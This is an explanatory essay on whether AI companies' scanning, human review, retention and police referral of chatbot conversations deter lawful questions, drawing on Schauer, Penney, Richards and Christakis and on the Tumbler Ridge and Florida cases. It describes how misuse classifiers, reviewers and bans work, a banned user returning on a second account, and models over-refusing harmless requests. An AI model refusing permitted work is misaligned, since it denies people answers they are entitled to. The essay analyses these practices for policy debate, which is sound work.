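# Does monitoring of AI conversations deter lawful use?

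## How AI conversations are monitored and what a chilling effect is

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them, often for matters they would hesitate to raise with a doctor or an employer. The companies that run the assistants use software to score conversations for signs of violence, fraud, child abuse and other prohibited use. They store some of the text, and their staff read a fraction of it. They also close accounts and occasionally call the police. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear the consequences of being observed, or are unsure what those consequences are. Whether monitoring has this effect, and how strongly, depends partly on the companies' practices and partly on users' beliefs about them.

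### From a question to a police report

Suppose a nurse on a palliative ward asks ChatGPT what dose of morphine would kill a frail patient with failing kidneys, because she wants to stay well below it. Her question is lawful and ordinary in clinical work, but a poisoner might word it the same way.

Software processes the message before any person does. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. A misuse classifier scores prompts or replies for signs of use that the provider's rules prohibit. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm, develop or procure weapons, or make threats, among many other things. The ban on facilitating suicide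 or self-harm comes closest to covering the nurse's messages. OpenAI has also strengthened ChatGPT's recognition of warning signs that build up over a long conversation, so two follow-up questions about sedatives could count for more than her first.

The system may then withhold an answer, either because the model's training leads it to decline or because a classifier blocks a reply that the model has already produced. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the second safeguard. Separately, a classifier may flag the conversation, which means marking it for blocking, storage or human review. The nurse would notice a refusal but might never learn of a flag. According to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), the Italian edition of its moderation page, the company "may" notify users with reasons when it takes enforcement action, but it makes no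 such offer for a flag that a reviewer dismisses.

At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss it, escalate it or act on it. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may detect a worrying signal but miss the user's intent or nuance. Anthropic bars its employees from reading consumer chats by default. It makes exceptions when users consent while sending feedback, and when designated safety staff need to see chats to enforce its usage policy.

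Google's human review is broader. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers, including some at outside contractors, read a subset of chats to improve the product as well as to enforce the rules, so a person may read a Gemini conversation that was never flagged. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops review for product improvement but not for safety. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies of five chatbot services and found that all five reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface.

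If the reviewer finds a violation, the provider warns the user or limits, suspends or bans the account. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. For some offences, the penalties follow a set sequence. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user who seeks material that sexualises children now gets a warning screen and a 24-hour suspension, and a repeat offender risks permanent removal.

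Bans are common, though the totals are a poor guide to the nurse's risk. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that figure covers bans for any reason, including opening an account from an unsupported country. Anthropic and OpenAI both hear appeals. OpenAI also assures users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure, but the assurance does not mention warnings or temporary suspensions.

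The last step, police referral, is the provider's own decision to report a user to law enforcement, and it is rare. OpenAI notifies police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", wording that has changed somewhat since 2025. Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Legal demands are separate because the authorities initiate them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026.

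A Florida case shows how monitoring of AI conversations can lead to an arrest. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 26 September a woman allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, her statements were severe enough to be sent to a human review team, and the team reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records list a felony charge dated 30 September. She later said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. Anthropic's privacy policy allows such disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

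### How long the companies keep the record

Retention is how long a provider keeps a conversation, including any time after the user deletes it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice give the current periods for consumer accounts.

| Provider | Ordinary chat | After the user deletes it | Flagged or human-reviewed chat |
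|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and de-identified chats | No fixed period; the security exception has no end date |
| Anthropic (Claude) | As long as "reasonably necessary"; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and policy violations | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
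| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Google removes it from the user's activity, but not the copies that reviewers have read | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years |

Temporary modes shorten these periods but do not end retention. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary chats, and chats held with Keep Activity off, for 72 hours. Google also disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to contractors, so a three-year copy reveals less about the user, although it would still contain any patient's name in the text.

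Deleting a conversation works well if nobody has flagged or reviewed it and much less well if somebody has, but the nurse can't tell which is true of hers.

Accounts that an employer or a developer pays for have different terms. In ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, the organisation's own retention policy governs saved files, and a workspace policy can also remove chats. OpenAI does not train its models on business data by default. When developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, the company keeps their data for up to 30 days by default, except for safety purposes, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic has a separate retention page for Claude for Work and for developers, and Google tells users with work and school accounts that different terms may apply.

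An employer can also observe how employees use ChatGPT on a work account. Enterprise administrators control how ChatGPT stores and deletes conversations, and OpenAI provides a compliance interface for retrieving files saved in the workspace. A nurse on a hospital account therefore has more reason to wonder whether the hospital is monitoring conversations, though less reason to worry about model training.

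### Schauer's definition

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American constitutional law, and the standard analysis is the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Youn (2013), citing that article, describes the effect as governmental action that indirectly deters a speaker from exercising rights under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. A libel law, for example, targets false and damaging statements, but it indirectly deters lawful speech when a newspaper drops a true story because the editor isn't certain how a court would read the law, knows that courts make mistakes, and could not afford to lose.

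With AI assistants, the observer is a private company, which the First Amendment does not bind. A chilling effect here therefore means that people leave lawful questions unasked, whether or not their constitutional rights are at stake. A company may also forbid what the law allows. OpenAI, for instance, prohibits use of its services for academic dishonesty, so a student who writes an essay unaided for that reason is obeying the rule rather than being deterred from a permitted use. The nurse's question, by contrast, is lawful, and nothing in the policy forbids a clinician from asking about toxicity in order to avoid it. If monitoring keeps her from asking, it has deterred a use that the policy was not meant to prevent.

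### The user's choice

Her decision can be written as a comparison. Let $V$ be the value to her of the assistant's answer, over and above what her next-best source would give her. Let $p$ be the chance, as she sees it, that the question brings a flag with consequences, and $C$ the cost of those consequences. She asks only if

$$V > p \times C.$$

Uncertainty about the rule and error in applying it both enter through $p$. Write $q$ for her credence that the provider treats her question as prohibited, $d$ for the chance she gives its systems of catching a prohibited question, and $e$ for the chance she gives them of flagging a permitted one by mistake. Then

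$$p = q\,d + (1-q)\,e.$$

In an invented example, the answer is worth \$10 to her in saved time, and a ban would cost her \$5,000, counting the loss of her stored work and an awkward conversation with her employer. She thinks there is a 2% chance that her question breaks the rules, in which case the system would have a 50% chance of catching it. If it doesn't break the rules, she puts the chance of a mistaken flag at 0.1%. Her $p$ is then about 1.1% and the expected cost is about \$55, which is more than the answer is worth, so she doesn't ask.

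If she were sure that the rules allowed her question and nothing else changed, only the risk of a mistaken flag would remain, the expected cost would fall to \$5, and she would ask. If instead the penalty were a tenth as large, the cost would be about \$5.50 and she would also ask. But if the company only eliminated mistaken flags, the cost would still be \$50 and she would not ask, because in this example she is mostly worried about what the rules allow. Better detection can even increase deterrence, because a higher $d$ raises the expected cost for anyone unsure whether their question is allowed. With a clearer rule and a less accurate classifier, most of the deterrence would come from mistaken flags instead.

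The published policies leave room for doubt about $q$. OpenAI's account actions "depend on the circumstances", and its criteria for police referral are deliberately flexible, since a user who plans violence may never spell out the target, means and timing. That reason is sensible, but the flexibility also leaves lawful users less sure how they will be treated. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold.

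All the terms on the cost side are the user's beliefs. A user who has never heard of monitoring has a $p$ of zero and can't be chilled by it, however aggressive the classifier is. A user who reads about the Florida arrest, with the sheriff's warning that "you are never truly anonymous", may raise $p$ even though the company has changed nothing. The true rate of wrongful flags therefore affects deterrence mainly to the extent that users learn of it.

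In this model, $V$ counts only what the answer is worth to the person asking. Much of the benefit here goes to the patient, so the nurse may give up questions that are worth asking once that benefit is included. The inequality also assumes that people weigh consequences. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, groups the conventional theories under fear of legal harm, such as a ban or a police visit, and fear of privacy harm, such as a stranger reading the chat. Both fit into $C$. He finds deterrence-based theories too limited and instead proposes a theory of social conformity, in which people under observation move towards what they think is normal behaviour. A nurse who is uneasy about seeming abnormal could avoid the word "lethal" without estimating a probability.

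### What chilling is easily confused with

It is a chilling effect if the nurse types her question, deletes it after thinking about who might read it, and doesn't look the answer up anywhere else. Several other outcomes can look similar from outside but call for different judgments.

Someone who intends to poison a relative may also type the question and delete it for fear of the logs. Monitoring is meant to deter this kind of misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, similarly introduces interventions meant to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. A fall in questions about lethal doses could mean that both would-be poisoners and nurses had been deterred, in unknown proportion, and the wording of the missing questions would not distinguish the two groups.

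Over-refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request. A nurse whose question is refused has lost the answer, but she was not deterred from asking, and the remedy is to change the model's training. Over-refusal and chilling can look alike in aggregate when a provider changes its rules. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported in October that OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks. If people get fewer answers on those subjects afterwards, the new limits are the obvious explanation. Over-refusal can still lead to chilling later, because a nurse who meets a stern refusal may conclude that she has been flagged and keep her next question to herself.

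She may also ask the question but leave out the patient's name, date of birth and ward. Companies recommend this. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* advises users to be thoughtful about sharing medical records and other personal details, and Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Leaving these details out does no harm if the answer is just as good. But if she also leaves out the patient's weight and kidney function because she fears someone will read them, she gets a worse answer about a drug for which both matter, and part of her question has been chilled.

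Displacement is moving a question to another tool, account or person instead of dropping it. The nurse might call the hospital pharmacist, check a drug reference, or ask a model running on her own computer, where no company reads the exchange. To OpenAI, this would look the same as if she had given up, but she still gets an answer, and her loss is only the difference in usefulness between the two sources. If a pharmacist is on duty, she may lose nothing or even get a better answer, but the loss could be considerable at three in the morning on an understaffed ward.

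## The case that monitoring deters lawful questions

In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the legal scholar Neil Richards worries less about people like the nurse, who knows what she wants to ask, than about people who haven't yet made up their minds. The case against monitoring is strongest when it starts with them. Jonathon Penney adds a theory of how people behave when someone may be watching, and Theodore Christakis argues that chatbot users have an unusual amount to lose.

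### Room to make up one's mind

Richards argues that watching people while they think, read or talk through political and social questions "can cause people not to experiment with new, controversial, or deviant ideas". He uses the term "intellectual privacy" for protection against this. He told Selinger in *What is intellectual privacy, and how yours is being violated* that everyone, not only intellectuals, needs it when "making up our minds about the world". In an earlier article, *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), he started from freedom of thought and worked outwards to private space, the right to read and confidential communication.

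Suppose a student asks Claude for the best arguments against democracy. She might end up more committed to democracy, but a stranger reading the log, which would consist largely of her questions, could take her for an extremist. If she considers that possibility, she may ask only about views she would be happy to defend. No rule forbids the conversation, and a law that protects speakers would not help her because she would be deterred before saying anything in public. Richards's argument applies naturally to AI conversations because they combine reading, thinking and confiding, although in 2013 he was writing about wiretaps, targeted advertising and e-readers that track a reader's page.

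Richards treats government and corporate surveillance as parts of one problem, because governments buy or subpoena what companies collect. He borrows the sociologist David Lyon's definition of surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes of influence, management, protection or direction. Because this definition includes protection, it covers a company that scans conversations to prevent murders, and the student may hold back even if the company's reasons are good.

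Richards's second harm is the power surveillance gives the watcher to blackmail people, discriminate against them or enforce rules selectively. This harm doesn't depend on anyone changing what they ask. Penney cites the historian Quentin Skinner on a related idea, held by some seventeenth-century writers, that people lose liberty merely by knowing they live under a power that can interfere with them at will. Someone who accepts this could object to OpenAI's discretion over police referrals even if every user carried on as before. That may be a good objection, but it is separate from the claim that monitoring silences people, and it needs different evidence.

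*Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a published reply to Richards, shares his concern for intellectual development but calls intellectual privacy "too narrow and politically fraught" as a principle for policy. It recommends limiting technologies capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance. The objection that the principle is too narrow has some merit for chatbots. A man who asks about a rash or a tax debt isn't experimenting with deviant ideas, but he may be just as reluctant to let a stranger read the conversation.

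### Conforming as well as falling silent

Richards describes people retreating from unusual ideas, and Penney's conformity theory also describes what they do instead. Penney writes that chilling effects "predominantly involve not just a deterrent effect, but a shaping effect". In his account, people who are unsure how to act sometimes fall silent, but most often they turn to more conventional speech or conduct.

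With a chatbot, conformity could change what people ask without changing how many questions they ask. A father with doubts about a vaccine might want the strongest evidence that it is unsafe, to see how well it stands up. If he thinks he is being monitored, he may ask why the vaccine is safe instead. He then gets an accurate answer that doesn't address that evidence, and he keeps his doubts. A company's count of conversations about vaccines would be the same either way.

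According to Chen (2026), in *Book review*, Penney objects that deterrence theory assumes people choose more rationally, and know the law better, than they do. People seem unlikely to know a chatbot's usage policy any better. In a July interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney gave the example of an airline passenger who notices someone reading over their shoulder and shifts in the seat, though not out of fear of punishment.

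He thinks such reactions are often unconscious, and that evolution favoured them because people who defied both a threat and their group were less likely to survive. *The Conforming Effect*, an earlier article by Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov, similarly drew on social psychology to argue that people under surveillance conform to group norms without realising it. The evolutionary explanation might account for why the effect exists, but it does not show how large the effect is among people typing alone to software.

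Penney's book *Chilling Effects* (2025) traces the effect to observation, uncertainty, how personal the threat is, and the power of whoever makes it. AI monitoring involves both uncertainty and power, since companies keep their criteria flexible and can close an account or call the police. Observation matters only to users who know or suspect that it happens. The threat is mostly impersonal, because a classifier scores everyone's messages. Penney holds that a threat aimed at a particular person chills more than a general awareness of mass surveillance. If he is right, routine scanning should have a fairly weak effect on most users and a much stronger one on someone who has just received a warning.

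The theory is also hard to test. Penney says people conform to the group they identify with, so a user whose friends admire trolling might become more abusive under observation. That's plausible, but it means that silence, politeness and abuse could all count as support unless researchers establish the norm independently. Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, show how to do this. In preregistered online experiments in the United States in 2021 and 2023, they asked participants for their views on gender and race and whether they would publish those views. Participants with progressive views were more willing to publish, which indicated a left-wing norm. Separately, awareness of possible publication made participants express less conservative views, a shift towards that norm. These participants faced a public audience, though, while a chatbot user faces at most a few reviewers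 they will never meet.

### Why a chat exposes more than a search

Much of Penney's evidence comes from search engines and Wikipedia, including his own study of Wikipedia traffic, so it matters whether chatbots are similar. Christakis thinks they differ in kind, writing in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, "A search query reveals a topic. A chatbot conversation reveals a life." Someone who searches for "symptoms headache nausea" reveals a worry, but if he describes three weeks of symptoms to a chatbot and adds that he hasn't told his wife and can't afford a specialist yet, he reveals something about his health, marriage and finances.

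Christakis adds that chatbot interfaces encourage users to confide by imitating a sympathetic adviser and keeping track of earlier exchanges, and that the companies store a connected account instead of a string of keywords and train new models on it by default. A human reviewer therefore learns far more from a chat than from a search query.

These differences raise both $C$, because exposure of such a conversation would do the user more harm, and $V$, because the details make the answer more useful. Christakis gives good reason to think that chatbot users have more at stake than searchers, but this doesn't show that they hold back more often.

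He also argues that users who can't tell how confidential a conversation is "self-censor, avoid high-value use cases, withhold key details", or else reveal too much because they wrongly feel safe.

Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek using policies, help pages and interface screens from February 2026. He found that the companies tend to describe human review as limited to a subset of chats, but rarely specify when a particular chat falls into that subset. To see what a worried user would read, he also asked each chatbot how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other users. All of them first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions, such as hiding the name of a new concept. Christakis didn't treat the answers as reliable accounts of company practice, since chatbots make things up.

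He examined documents and screens rather than users' behaviour, so he did not measure self-censorship. He concedes that the evidence on what users expect "remains thin", and some of the surveys he cites suggest that many people aren't holding back. In a 2024 Deloitte survey, 62% of US users of generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a UK study, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

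Christakis anticipates this objection. He argues that over-disclosure and self-censorship have the same cause, because users who can't judge the risk will err in both directions. He may well be right, but a change in the total amount people disclose wouldn't show it, since unclear rules could make some people more open and others more guarded. Researchers would have to find out whether guarded users disclosed more, and careless ones became more careful, once the rules were clearer. He also cites people who run models on their own computers to confirm that distrust has consequences. Those people are still asking their questions, so at most this is evidence that distrust moves questions elsewhere.

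### What users have reason to fear

OpenAI disclosed in 2025, partway through a long post about mental health, that it might report users to the police if its reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected the largely hostile reaction. Many readers thought armed police would make a mental health crisis worse. The AI developer Charles McGuinness recalled Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance and suspected that "interesting" chats might already be going to the government. The article also raised the possibility of someone impersonating an enemy, typing threats into ChatGPT and getting the enemy's home raided. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, called the policy a predictable response to lawsuits and press criticism over harm to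 unwell users.

The comment most relevant to lawful use came from Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, who pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes, so a risk of reports to the police could be a problem for them. That gives these lawyers good reason to be careful. But nobody quoted in the article describes a question they stopped asking, and people who are furious with a company can still use its product every day.

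The contractor reports of September 2026 concern a different practice. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies to improve the chatbot, for instance by making it flatter users less. The contractors don't see usernames. But according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of the user's stored memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

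A user who reads this has good reason to leave things out. But that isn't an argument against misuse monitoring, because OpenAI could stop scanning for threats and still pay people to rate replies.

Chatbot conversations can also be exposed in court. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes an August 2026 Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies over alleged harm to his mental health, and defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. A partner at law firm Morgan & Morgan said the messages didn't affect the outcome, but that a fifteen-year-old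 may type things he wouldn't tell a therapist, without realising where they could end up.

The lawyers could get that message without a classifier flagging it, because they needed only a stored record and a legal way to obtain it. In many criminal cases, the police don't have to go to the AI company. One case in TechSpot's account does overlap with monitoring. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Monitoring is meant to catch conversations like his, but a lawful user who hears of the case may still become more wary.

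### From fear to an unasked question

All this makes caution reasonable. The weakest step in the argument is the next one, from having reason for caution to asking different questions.

The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is a weaker objection than it looks to the claim that monitoring AI conversations deters lawful questions. The Court refused to let people challenge government surveillance on the ground that it chilled them, calling the harm "too speculative" and the injuries "self-inflicted". But it was deciding who may sue, and calling an injury self-inflicted is close to admitting that people had changed their behaviour. Chatbot users also have less to speculate about than people who suspect a secret programme, because the companies acknowledge that they scan conversations.

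The empirical doubts are more serious. Penney cites the legal scholars David Sklansky, who found little evidence that surveillance chills people, and Leslie Kendrick, who called the empirical basis for such claims "flimsy". Penney told Hendrix that research has since moved "long past the conversation as to whether chilling effects exist". He may be right about surveillance in general, but the traffic studies he described in that interview looked at what happened after the Snowden disclosures and the end of the federal right to abortion. A 2020 review by Moritz Büchi and colleagues, which Penney also cites, found the effect of company practices on behaviour particularly "under-researched". If government surveillance led some readers to avoid some Wikipedia articles, a similar effect on ChatGPT users is more likely, but that doesn't show how large the effect would be.

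Monitoring could deter lawful questions even though some people tell chatbots too much. Court files contain only what people typed, so a teenager who decided not to ask and closed the app wouldn't appear in them. Likewise, ChatGPT's more than 900 million users could include many who avoid a few subjects.

To support the argument, researchers would first need to find out how many users know about the monitoring. When Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users know that people read their chats, the person said "No". If most users are also unaware of misuse monitoring, its present effect must be small, though publicity could increase it. Researchers would then need to show that people who learn of the monitoring ask fewer lawful but sensitive questions, while asking as many as before about recipes and spreadsheets. They would also need to show that these people don't ask the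 sensitive questions elsewhere instead.

An experiment could also test what deters users by telling some about police referral, others about contractors and others about court cases, and then comparing what they ask. If only the users who hear about contractors hold back, weakening misuse monitoring would not bring back any of the lost questions.

Conformity would be harder to detect. In a survey, researchers have to ask people what they would have typed if nobody had been watching. If Penney is right that the adjustment is often unconscious, the father with doubts about the vaccine could sincerely answer that he would have typed the same thing, even if monitoring had changed his question. Researchers would need to compare the actual questions of parents who know about the monitoring with those of similar parents who don't, to see which group more often asks for the evidence against the vaccine.

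## The case that monitoring is needed and its deterrent cost is small or unproven

In June 2025, OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account over activity related to gun violence and did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. This is the clearest example of the harm that monitoring might prevent. Sceptics who doubt that monitoring deters lawful use also argue that people still ask chatbots enormous numbers of very sensitive questions, and that nobody has shown how many lawful questions people avoid asking because of it.

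### The account OpenAI closed

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the user but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referring her to the police.

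On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) counted another 27 people wounded. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had been using a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return, and passed that account to the police. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

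The scanning worked, and without it OpenAI would have had nothing to refer to the police, which supports monitoring. But by June 2025 the system had flagged the conversations and a person had read them, so scanning more messages would not have changed what happened next. Banning the user did little on its own, because she came back with a second account. Referring the case to the police might have made a difference, as might a better way of spotting that account.

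The lawsuits dispute parts of OpenAI's account. In March, the parents of a critically wounded girl alleged that the company knew the attacker was planning a mass attack (Associated Press, 2026). In April, families and victims filed seven cases in San Francisco. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were present at the shooting filed thirty more on 2 September, which accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety. British Columbia filed its own suit in California later that month.

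The Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon separates admitted facts from contested ones in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026). OpenAI admits that it closed the account and did not call the police. The plaintiffs allege that its safety team recommended calling the police and that management chose only to suspend the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in that decision. The families also say the company failed to act when the attacker opened a second account, but O'Leary says it learned of that account only after the attack. Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who made the decision, or whether a report would have stopped the killings.

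The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations would settle some of this, but they aren't public. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give her government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

What the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote matters for lawful users too. If she described a plan, OpenAI could have a rule that catches people like her and almost no one else. But if she wrote about guns and killing much as crime novelists, gamers and angry teenagers do, any rule broad enough to catch her would also catch many of them. People who cite Tumbler Ridge as proof that companies should report more users are assuming that she described a plan. They may well be right, but so far only OpenAI and perhaps the police can know.

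### A looser rule for calling the police

OpenAI has since made referral easier. In August 2025, two months after the ban, it said it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The newer wording drops "may", requires a risk rather than a threat, and no longer requires the harm to be serious or physical. The decision still rests on the judgement of OpenAI's staff, however, and the prosecutors' group described below complains that the company has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to hurt someone.

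Some of these changes began before the attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria "several months" earlier with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. She added that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol if it discovered the account today.

That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", because the attack came eight months after the ban. The conversations may have pointed to imminent violence that the attacker then put off. If not, OpenAI is now willing to report people who may not become violent for months, if ever, and users who rely on its published wording will underestimate how readily it contacts the police.

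Other parts of the system are tightening too. O'Leary promised to periodically review the thresholds automated systems use to detect possible violence, establish direct contacts with Canadian police, and better detect people who return after a ban. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

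Prosecutors want the companies to go further. *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (Sisak, 2026) reports that 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others on 3 December. They asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, and for referral of serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. They also want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user says the conversation is role play. This last condition would stop users from ending the protocol with a false claim of role play, but it would also keep the protocol running for a novelist who only later explained that the murderer was fictional.

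The legal incentives mostly favor reporting. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over a report it did not make, which gives any company in its position a reason to report borderline cases. However, Jeong notes that under Korean law, a company that volunteers a user's conversations to investigators can face a dispute over whether the emergency was urgent enough to justify it. He adds that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may take on more responsibility than one that never looks, because a court could treat it as controlling the risk. A strict ruling against OpenAI might therefore lead some companies to refer more users and others to stop looking.

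In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". This exception covers a large group of users. That October, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

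For these users, deterrence could lead to deaths, because someone who fears a police visit may not tell anyone about the danger. OpenAI said it made the exception for privacy, so the exception is not evidence that the company had measured such an effect. It does show that a company can scan for danger without reporting every kind to the police. However, the exception can reassure only users who know about it, and someone who has read only that OpenAI reports people to the police could reasonably assume that it would report them too.

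### Over 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI reported over 200 referrals for July to September 2026 and says they are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with any earlier quarter.

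The number of referrals is tiny relative to ChatGPT's use, which supports the sceptics. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). That works out to about one referral per quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users, so a typical user's chance of being referred over a year is roughly one in 1.1 million. Even someone who thought a police visit would cost them \$1 million would face an expected cost of about 90 cents a year.

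The calculation is a good reason to doubt that a well-informed person would avoid asking about medication or tax for fear of the police. But it leaves out bans, which are far more common than referrals, and it may not apply to atypical users, such as a public defender who discusses violent crimes all day. Most people have also never seen these figures.

The figure looks larger when compared with government requests for users' content. OpenAI counted 146 of those in the first half of 2026, a period twice as long, plus only 28 emergency requests. The company now seems to refer users to the police more often than governments ask it for users' conversations. Both numbers are small compared with the 126,597 reports it made to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation over the same six months. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, so those reports do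 not depend on OpenAI's judgement about who might become violent, and few critics of monitoring object to them.

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

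The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is right, but if the lawyer is right, a man spent nearly two months in custody based on half a conversation. The missing half could matter a great deal, for instance if it showed that he and the chatbot were writing a story. OpenAI would count one referral in either case. Judging by the dates, he seems to have gone into custody around 20 June, so this referral probably isn't among the 200, which began in July.

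A count like this can't show that referrals prevent violence or that they are often mistaken. If OpenAI reports 400 next quarter, the increase could come from a rise in dangerous users, better detection, looser criteria or more errors. Arrest figures would be more informative, but many people who make threats never carry them out, so an arrest doesn't necessarily mean an attack was prevented. To judge the benefit and the error rate, outsiders would need to know how often police found evidence such as a weapon or a written plan, and how often they found someone who was writing fiction, joking or temporarily distressed. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027 but has not committed to including either figure.

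### The Florida arrest

In the Florida case from September 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. This is a clearer example of what referral is for, though some of the details people repeat about it come from a single document.

The arrest and the charge are matters of record. The Next Web's *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (2026) reports that the woman was charged with a felony under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorist attack. She has a public defender, and the court scheduled her arraignment for 2 November. The wording of her messages and the account that Anthropic's systems flagged them and its staff contacted the police both come from the arrest report. Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October.

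Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) also warns readers to attribute the sequence of events to the arrest report, not the company. Anthropic's disclosure policy makes the investigators' account plausible, but it doesn't show which procedure the staff followed in this case.

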